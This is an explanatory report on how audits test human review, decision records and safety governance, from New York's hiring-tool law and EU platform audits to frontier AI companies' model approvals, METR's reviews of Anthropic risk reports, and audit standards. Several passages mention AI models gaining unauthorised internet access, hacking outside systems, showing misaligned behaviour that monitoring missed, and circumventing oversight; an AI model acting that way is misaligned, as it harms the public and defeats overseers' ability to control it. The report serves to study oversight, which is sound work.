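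This test measures one property precisely. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose people by lottery would have ratios close to 1. It also doesn't cover age, disability or anything the recruiter does. The tool's own selection rates may be the same whether a recruiter reads every application or accepts every score.

Human review affects whether the law applies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. An employer who believes that its recruiters exercise real judgement can therefore decide that it needs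 no audit. The ICO's findings suggest that such beliefs are often wrong, and the bias audit doesn't test them.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 bias audits (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers were probably breaking the law, while some may not have used automated tools or may have judged that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because a website doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

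The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the State Comptroller audited that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, found it ineffective. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. Although these were only potential violations, a few borderline judgements can't explain so large a gap.

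DLA Piper reports that the department had its own workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and hadn't consulted the city's technology office. Repeating the reviews revealed the missed problems, which reading the workbook alone would not have done.

The auditors also tested how the city handled complaints by calling its 311 hotline about automated hiring tools. 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. This mattered because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It had particular trouble identifying employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants to those employers may not know that a tool screened them, so they are unlikely to complain.

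The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and write procedures, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Interviews could show how recruiters use the scores, which the published audits can't. A demonstration would show that a recruiter can reject the tool's advice, but the department would still need records of past decisions to find out whether recruiters ever do.

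### A broad mandate: the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much wider task. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with their duties under the Act. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024.

Some of these duties concern human review. Under Article 20, a platform may not use automated means alone to decide a user's complaint that it wrongly removed a post. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. Platforms must also explain each removal to the user and send the explanation to a public database. An auditor could compare that database with the platform's internal log, although the platform supplies both. The Act entitles the auditor to access all relevant data and the platform's premises, so access should be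 far better than in a consensual audit.

The Commission's delegated regulation on audit method calls for reasonable assurance and bars platforms from influencing the choice of sample. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month after receiving the recommendations to report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so.

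The Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and auditors can reasonably interpret "diligent" in different ways. One auditor could measure how quickly moderators respond, while another could have experts decide a sample of reports again and count the moderators' mistakes. Both might give their platforms a positive conclusion, although only the second would have tested the quality of the decisions. The platform also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and it has an interest in choosing ones it can meet.

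This arrangement can be defended because a marketplace, a search engine and a social network do such different things that a single benchmark might suit none of them. The auditor can also criticise a benchmark in the published report. To limit conflicts of interest, the Act bars auditors who have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous 12 months, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. These rules do more to prevent bribery and divided loyalties than to prevent vague criteria. An honest auditor can still give a favourable conclusion against a weak benchmark, and such a benchmark is harder to spot because platforms may remove confidential information from the published report.

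### Which checks were left out, and why

| Examination | Decision records | Human review | Overrides | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithms, 2022 | Whether organisations compared inputs with outputs, and who had access | Officials' role, from interviews and documents | One agency had not analysed differences between applications and awards | Missing analysis and choice of method |
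| UK recruitment tools, 2024 | Records of providers' own checks | Procedures and training | How some providers used changed grades | Recruiters, not providers, made the hiring decisions |
| UK employers, 2025–26 | Evidence that employers volunteered | Whether managers looked at low-scoring candidates | No outcomes for candidates | Voluntary access |
| Local Law 144 bias audits | Not required | Not required | Not required | Law |
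| Digital Services Act audits | Within the mandate | Within the mandate for complaints | Within the mandate when staff reverse a removal | Open-ended criteria |

The legal gap is clearest in New York City, where an auditor could carry out a flawless bias audit without ever seeing a recruiter's decision. The Digital Services Act does cover human review, but it leaves a lot of choice in how to test it, so widening the mandate alone would not be enough.

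The gap in the ICO's work is mostly due to limited access. Its first project covered the companies that built the tools, but other companies made the decisions that mattered to candidates. Its second project covered some of those other companies, but only with their agreement. An auditor with legal powers could have demanded the screening records for a random sample of rejected candidates and checked whether anyone had opened their answers.

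Missing records were a problem in the Netherlands, where two organisations that had outsourced their algorithms couldn't show whether the suppliers controlled the risks. But the Court of Audit had broad powers and could inspect the models, so a lack of legal power or access doesn't explain why it didn't measure how well officials reviewed individual cases. The time required may be part of the reason. Four of the nine algorithms made some decisions automatically and passed the rest to officials. If the auditors had reconstructed 59 of the officials' decisions for each of the four, at six hours per case, it would have taken 1,416 hours, or most of a year's work for one person, in addition to the rest of the audit.

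## Auditing safety decisions inside frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company makes few decisions about whether to train a powerful model, let its own staff use it or release it to the public, so an auditor can read the file on every one. It is harder to establish that the company has listed every decision, and to say what it should have done before making each one.

### Finding every decision

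Anyone can tell when a company releases a model publicly, but internal deployment, in which a company lets its staff or its own automated systems use a new model, may leave no trace outside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outside users. On 15 July 2026, the date to which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. The report has a section on the review Anthropic carries out before such use.

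As with the decision letters at the benefits agency, the auditor needs a count that doesn't come from the approval files. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a possible source, a central system that tracks every job in which a research model generates output, including training and evaluation jobs. Suppose such a system showed staff running 14 models in a quarter, but the company could produce approvals for only 12. One of the other two might be a minor variant that an earlier approval covered, and the other a model that nobody approved. OpenAI built Control Room to stop jobs quickly, not to supply audit evidence, so an auditor would first have to test its coverage, perhaps by starting a job from an ordinary researcher's account and checking that it appears.

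Auditors could use the same records to confirm a decision to stop work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The job records for those dates should show the work stopping and restarting, and any exceptions should have an override record.

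### Following one decision through the records

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has since begun to change its controls. In August 2026 it described the original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. An auditor therefore has to find out which version was in force on the day of each decision.

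In this invented example, a company with a similar chain of approval wants its engineers to use a new model, Model K, to write code. Its safety framework says that if a model completes at least half of a set of 40 hacking tasks, the company must cut the model off from the internet before anyone uses it. The auditor would look for these records:

| Step | Record to seek | What to compare it with |
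|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | Log of every test run, including abandoned ones | Computing jobs that the testing team started |
| Risk report | Each saved draft, with comments | The evaluation logs |
| Committee papers | The exact files sent, and when | Log of who opened them |
| Dissent | Written objections and the replies to them | Private interviews, including with former staff |
| Approval | Who decided, when, and under which framework version | When staff first used the model |
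| Conditions | Each condition, with a named owner and a deadline | System settings on that date |
| Follow-up | Retests, incident reports and later minutes | Alerts from monitoring software |

According to its risk report, Model K completed 19 of the 40 tasks, one short of the threshold. The job records show three runs, with scores of 19, 21 and 22. There could be a good reason to discard the two higher scores, such as a fault that revealed the answers to the model, but nobody recorded one.

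The choice of run matters because the scores vary by chance. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of completing each task. The probability that it scores below 20 in a single run is about 44%, so the probability that it does so at least once in three runs is:

1 − (1 − 0.44)³ ≈ 0.82

A company that can pick which run to report will usually be able to pass such a model. Even without this selection, a single run is imprecise, since 19 successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 33% to 63%. The framework should therefore set the number of runs and how to combine their results before testing starts.

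The auditor next reconstructs what the committee knew, much as they would for a benefits reviewer. Members received the risk report the evening before they met on 11 March. They didn't receive a message that one of the testers had sent two days earlier, objecting to the use of the lowest score. The minutes accurately record that no one dissented at the meeting, but the tester who had objected wasn't there.

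Objections can easily go unrecorded. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels if they expect a reviewer to read their messages. The auditor can offer interviews or surveys that protect people's identities, and can ask the testers whether they disagreed with the report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. To test such an allegation, an auditor would look for each warning, who received it and what they wrote in reply. Executives can have good reasons to reject a warning, but the auditor can't assess those reasons if nobody answered the warning.

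The committee approved Model K on the condition that monitoring software record every session and that the testers repeat the hacking tasks within 30 days. Access records show that engineers had been using the model since 6 March, five days before the approval. The monitoring was on, but the retest took place on 2 May, three weeks late. The auditor asks whether anyone authorized to extend the deadline did so, and what the retest found. If the model scored 24, the company had also kept it connected to the internet for those three weeks without knowing that it was over the threshold.

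### Turning a safety framework into tests

Some of these findings, such as the early access, are clear breaches, but others depend on how the auditor reads the framework. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues set out a method for compliance reviews and described three ways to turn a framework into something a reviewer can assess.

The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, for instance as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. Readers can easily match the grades to the published framework, but two reviewers may interpret a vague commitment differently.

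With a control framework, the company or a firm it hires states an objective and lists controls that should achieve it. The reviewer then marks each control as implemented or not. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

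A process maturity framework rates a process on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. For forecasts of when models will reach dangerous capabilities, the lowest of five levels means the company makes few or no forecasts, and the third means it makes them consistently and its managers use them in decisions. This approach suits complicated processes, but it costs more, and a company can improve its score without fixing the fault that caused a bad decision. For a decision like the one about Model K, controls are easier to audit because each one either happened before the approval or didn't.

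#### A vague commitment made testable

One commitment that Homewood and colleagues use as an example is to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", the document on what a model can do. A company could meet it by emailing a friendly professor the day after release. Presumably the purpose is to let people who didn't write the report find its mistakes while the company can still act on them. For the external half of the commitment, an auditor could propose these controls:

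1. At least two outside experts receive the full report five working days before the decision.
2. Their written comments reach the decision-makers unedited.
3. The company answers each comment in writing before it decides.

Suppose the company made six such decisions in the year. The auditor gets the experts' own copies of the report and their comments, compares them with the committee's papers, and checks the dates against the approval date. A decision fails if any of the three steps is missing or late. If one expert's copy omits the two higher scores for Model K, that decision fails the first control even though the expert replied on time.

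The framework doesn't specify two experts or five days, so someone has to choose and justify those numbers. The company should agree them with the auditor before the year begins, just as an auditor defines a failure before drawing a sample. Homewood and colleagues also want companies to make the commitments themselves more specific. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and they suggest stating the conditions that would trigger a consultation. Where a commitment is too vague to test, the reviewer can report that compliance is impossible to determine. This is more useful than a pass and shows the company which sentence to rewrite.

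#### What each class of information would reveal

Each of Homewood and colleagues' four classes of information would show a different part of what happened with Model K. Structural sources, such as board minutes, would show that the company had named a decision-maker and that an approval existed. Procedural sources, such as approval emails, would show how late the papers went out. Operational sources, such as message threads, would contain the tester's objection. Only technical sources, such as system logs and evaluation results, would show the two missing runs and the early access.

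The records that could contradict the company's account are often the most confidential. Homewood and colleagues rate board minutes as moderately confidential and system logs, evaluation results and operational messages as highly confidential. Companies have reason to worry that reviewers could misuse their access to these records. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers read documents on site and logging every file they open.

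Homewood and colleagues outline three audit packages. In the most modest, an accounting firm reads structural documents, and the company only has to announce that a review took place. In the most thorough, accountants and subject experts use all four classes of information every 12 months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. An audit under the most modest package might have found no problem with the decision on Model K.

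### What companies had promised by late 2025

Whichever package a company chooses, its framework has to contain commitments an auditor can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

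Audit scores were especially low. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, while Microsoft scored highest at 50%. All 12 scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Seven scored 10% or less for having people whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

Companies did much better on go/no-go decisions, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50% for their protocols. Six scored 75% because they stated who decides and on what basis. An auditor could therefore check that the right person approved a model. But companies often hadn't committed to having anyone challenge that person, so the auditor would have no commitment to check this against. Several frameworks also let a company measure its risk against its competitors'. Under Anthropic's, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without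 equivalent ones. If a company relied on such a clause, the auditor should ask what it knew about the competitor at the time.

These scores measure written commitments, not practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company with a thin framework may be more careful than its documents suggest, but it has given an auditor little to test.

### OpenAI's review gates

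By November 2026 OpenAI had described more specific checkpoints. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and its frontier training runs have no live internet access. For internal deployment, it tests a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and closely monitors its behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protections against large-scale misuse.

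Gates like these should each leave a dated record that an auditor can compare with the date the model was first used. The auditor would also have to settle when a gate applies. A researcher might share an unfinished model with 20 colleagues "for testing", or staff might receive an updated version of a model that had already passed. The company should have a written rule for both cases.

Training has no obvious moment of decision, since a run can last for weeks and the model changes throughout. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft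 or nuclear plants. For now, an auditor could fairly check whether the documentation existed before each run continued and whether anybody had stopped a run because of it, but it would be premature to hold the documentation to aviation standards.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same gate can deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make the difference visible:

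| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
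| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with enough access to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at any level might catch a company lying, since a careless employee could leave the two missing runs in a shared folder. But only at AAL-4 can an auditor conclude that there was no material deception. At AAL-1, a company that handed over only the 19-point run would probably deceive the auditor. An AAL-2 auditor might ask for the list of computing jobs and find the other runs, unless the company had edited the list first. To rule that out, the auditor would need records that the company couldn't have altered, covering everywhere it might have run the tests.

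Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so every current report on a frontier company relies to some extent on the company's honesty. Readers should expect the auditor to state this reliance.

The levels also address abstraction errors, the mistake of judging a whole company by one component. Suppose an auditor repeats every test of a released chatbot and finds the published scores accurate. The auditor has still learned nothing about a stronger model that the company's engineers are using internally, or about a manager who can switch off that model's monitoring. Conversely, a company that keeps excellent minutes may have run poor tests.

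### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public record of outside scrutiny comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version would leave out.

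In a second review in March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis, and noted minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended that readers rely on its review of the first. An auditor should likewise keep the version that decision-makers saw, since a later draft may already address the criticisms.

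From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

In October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had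 left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A company can mislead the public about its safety record without making a false statement. Suppose it publishes ten incidents, nine of which its monitors caught, and withholds ten others, of which they caught three. The public would calculate a catch rate of 90%, but the full record gives 60%. The published figure would mislead even if the company had good security reasons to withhold each incident. A reviewer who isn't allowed to describe the withheld incidents can at least say whether leaving them out made the company look better or worse.

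Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could therefore test Anthropic's argument, but they had no minutes or interviews from which to establish how anyone had reached a decision. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

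METR had much greater access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, which drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI has started a comparable arrangement, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR as one of four outside groups in a pilot.

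### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
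2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

For Model K, the internet cut-off is part of the first layer. The internal team should have found the missing runs, and the outside auditor should have checked how well that team searched for them. The board committee should have asked about the late retest.

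All six companies were among the 12 that Stelling and colleagues had scored nine months earlier, when most frameworks promised no internal audit, so the second and third layers are a real addition on paper. They also concern whether controls work, not just whether a policy exists. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Until they do, two companies could each hire an outside auditor but use very different standards for whether a control works.

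### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some duties binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation but note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

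New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. With the amendments agreed at signing, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law, as signed, requires an independent audit of whether a company complied.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The final Code, published in July 2025, also expects them to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do this assessment themselves. The Code separately calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a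 qualified evaluator and not found one. These evaluators might never see the committee papers.

A company can have one document for regulators and another for its own decisions. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its new Frontier Governance Framework covers specific legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. The risk process in the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models released externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. An audit against that framework alone could miss commitments in the Preparedness Framework.

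### Compliance and sound judgement

The November review shows how a decision can be sound without complying with a company's policy. If the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic could have missed a trigger in its own policy while being right that the risk was low. Conversely, Model K's developers would have complied with their framework if they had reported all three runs and cut off the internet on time, but engineers might still have been unwise to use the model if the 40 tasks were a poor measure of real hacking.

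Auditors have good reasons to check only compliance. Different auditors can repeat the test and should get the same answer. The company knows the criteria in advance, and a regulator needs a definite rule before imposing a fine. An auditor who judges whether the decision was right becomes a second decision-maker, but one who knows less than the company and does not share its responsibility for the outcome.

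Companies that promise little can more easily comply with their own rules. A framework that scores 8% contains fewer commitments to break than one that scores 34%, so a public ranking by compliance could put the company with the weaker framework first. A company can also change its rules. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. The auditor should apply the version in force when the decision was made and also report whether the decision would have failed under the previous version.

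To judge fairly whether a decision was sound, an auditor can use only what the company knew, or could have found out, when it decided. METR's March 2026 review took into account that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about the model's risk in March, but it can't justify the decision to release the model, because nobody had that evidence at the time.

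For Model K, the auditor could ask ten outside experts to make the decision again. Five would receive the committee's original papers, and five would receive the same papers plus the two missing runs and the tester's objection. If four of the first group approved the model and only one of the second did, the omission probably mattered, and the fault would lie more with whoever prepared the papers than with the committee. If most of both groups refused, the committee's judgement would be in doubt. With five people in each group, only a large difference would mean much. Experts who know enough about frontier models are also scarce, and many work for the company or its competitors.

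## How audit methods are being standardised and who checks the auditors

An accounting firm, a certification body and a team of AI researchers could each audit the benefits agency in very different ways and find nothing seriously wrong. The accountants might have tested 45 reviews, the certification body might have checked that the agency has a process for managing AI risks, and the researchers might have spent two weeks trying to make the AI fail. A claimant who heard only that the agency had passed an audit couldn't tell which of these the auditor had done.

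Accountants and certification bodies have published standards that auditors of AI governance can use. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI systems. Accountants use another international standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. US accountants report on computer systems through SOC 2 examinations, under rules set by their professional body, the AICPA. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Specialist evaluators such as METR mostly design their own methods.

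| Route | What the auditor mainly tests | Form of the conclusion | Who supervises the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages its AI | Certificate | Accreditation body |
| ISAE 3000 | A stated claim, against agreed criteria | Limited or reasonable assurance | Accountancy regulators and professional bodies |
| SOC 2 | Controls over an information system | Accountant's opinion, in a report | Licensing boards and AICPA peer review |
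| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's controls and behaviour | Certificate | AIUC's accreditation scheme |
| Specialist evaluation | A model, or a company's argument that its risk is low | Report in the evaluator's own terms | Often nobody |

### Certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal checks. A certificate means that this management system meets the standard. It doesn't show whether any particular decision was correct, so the agency could hold a certificate in a week when its reviewers confirmed every wrong refusal.

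The standard calls for organisations to log events while an AI system is in use and to keep evidence that staff are competent, but it largely leaves auditors to decide how to test this. An auditor who matches decision letters with log entries, plants errors and searches for unrecorded overrides could recommend certification, and so could one who instead reads the logging policy and the training certificates.

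A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies. BSI, the UK's standards body, calls it the first international standard of its kind, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*. BSI also warned of a shortage of qualified auditors. It said that hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises doubts about independence. Accreditation began before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in 2025. The audit firm Sensiba reports that ANAB, a US accreditation body, approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024.

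### Accountants' reports

Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can test almost any claim for which suitable criteria exist, including an agency's claim that a person reviews every decision. The standard wasn't written for AI, so the criteria determine whether anyone checks the log, the reviewers or the overrides. If the criteria require a complete log, the accountant needs evidence that it is complete, but if they require only "appropriate human oversight", the accountant has to decide what that means.

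A SOC 2 examination covers controls related to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, so it is much better evidence that they operate effectively. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, though companies often present it as one on their websites.

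The company identifies the controls it relies on to meet the SOC 2 criteria, and the accountant tests those. If human review isn't among them, the accountant doesn't need to test reviewers' competence or look for missing override records. A SOC 2 report would also normally cover the supplier that hosts the agency's AI, but the reviewers work for the agency, so a clean report on the supplier wouldn't test the agency's public claim.

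### AIUC-1 and the joint offering

AIUC-1 is stricter about what the AI does. Its July 2026 version, reproduced with AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, includes outside tests at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools, among other things. An AI platform built by the accounting firm KPMG gained the certificate in August, and KPMG (2026) reported that the platform had undergone more than 900 technical tests.

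The standard demands much less of the people around the AI. It requires logging, but *Log model activity* on myctrl.tools, which reproduces the requirement as of April 2026, lists a screenshot of the logging code or settings as the typical evidence. Making gaps in the log detectable was only a supplemental control. That screenshot would have looked fine at the benefits agency, where the logging code could work correctly on the approval screen and never receive the 1,728 missing refusals.

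Flagging high-risk outputs for human review is optional in AIUC-1, and human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental. An organisation that sets up a review process may document its decisions and check regularly that the process works, but the standard includes no test of how many errors reviewers catch. No requirement specifically covers override records, although one calls for evidence of who approved changes to the system.

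These choices make sense for an agent that acts without waiting for anyone, but they make AIUC-1 a poor guide to whether the agency's ten reviewers do their job. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a certificate ordinarily shows that specified criteria have been met, whereas assurance about a particular deployment concerns whether its controls are well designed and, where relevant, work. It disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance.

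In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and retests the agent every quarter. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It brings together accountants' experience of testing controls and technical tests of an agent's behaviour, a combination neither had alone. But both parts largely let the audited company decide whether to include human review, so buying both wouldn't guarantee a completeness check or a seeded-error test.

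Specialist evaluators have no such template. They can ask for every override record if they think it matters, but nothing requires them to. Krywko reports in a September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier company involves.

### What may change in the United States

The AICPA is consulting on a revision of the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, training data and the risks of automated decision-making, among other topics. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and firms may adopt them earlier.

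Under the existing criteria, points of focus guide the accountant, who doesn't have to address each one. Unless that changes, a new point about automated decisions would lead accountants to ask better questions but wouldn't oblige anyone to compare letters with log entries.

O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA opened a separate consultation in November on how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports. This could matter for human review, because if a company had to state who checks its AI's outputs, the accountant could test that claim.

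Legislators are also interested in outside verification. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, lists recent state laws, proposed federal bills and calls from industry. Some proposals would require independent audits of particular uses of AI. Others would set up independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify models against specific claims or requirements. Others would create a single testing body, have a government body approve systems before release, or place outsiders inside AI companies.

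The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, worries that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The risk of protecting companies over the public would become severe if a law treated a certificate as a defence in court. Companies would then have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, because a weak certificate would protect them as well as a strong one.

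### What a common method has to settle

Auditors need shared definitions before they can compare results, because different definitions of an override can produce different but correct rates for the same year. The agency's override rate was 4.4% according to its own register and 5.8% when the auditor compared letters with recommendations. It would be higher still if the auditor also counted cases in which reviewers changed the AI's input until they got the recommendation they wanted.

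A common method should also set the minimum evidence for each kind of claim. A claim about every decision could require a count of decisions from a source outside the log. A claim that reviewers catch errors could require a seeded-error test, or having experts decide a random sample of cases again. The draft logging standards will specify some of what a log entry contains, but auditors will still need to count the entries. For high-risk uses in finance, AIUC suggests an evidence package that would include software versions, test conditions, pass marks, findings and their severity, and exceptions with expiry dates. A second auditor could use it to repeat much of the first auditor's work.

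A single compulsory sample size would suit few audits. It would be more useful to require every report to state what counted as a failure, how the auditor chose the records and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. A reader could then see that finding no failures in ten records is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Grading is harder to standardise because existing schemes combine findings in different ways. Suppose an auditor finds that reviewers at the agency skipped the payslips in 12 of 200 claims, but that a monthly check by team leaders later caught most of the resulting errors. The Dutch Court of Audit's approach would count the monthly check as reducing the remaining risk, so the agency might pass. Under the rules for audits of large online platforms, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A common scale would need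 a rule on whether one control can make up for another, and should tie serious grades to the harm done to claimants.

Reports should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Suppose the auditor requests 60 randomly chosen files, the agency withholds three, and the other 57 pass. If the auditor ignores the missing three, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5.1%. If they count the three as failures, as financial auditors ordinarily do when evidence is missing, that limit rises to 12.4%. The agency may have a lawful reason to withhold a file, but readers need to know that it was withheld and which conclusion this weakened.

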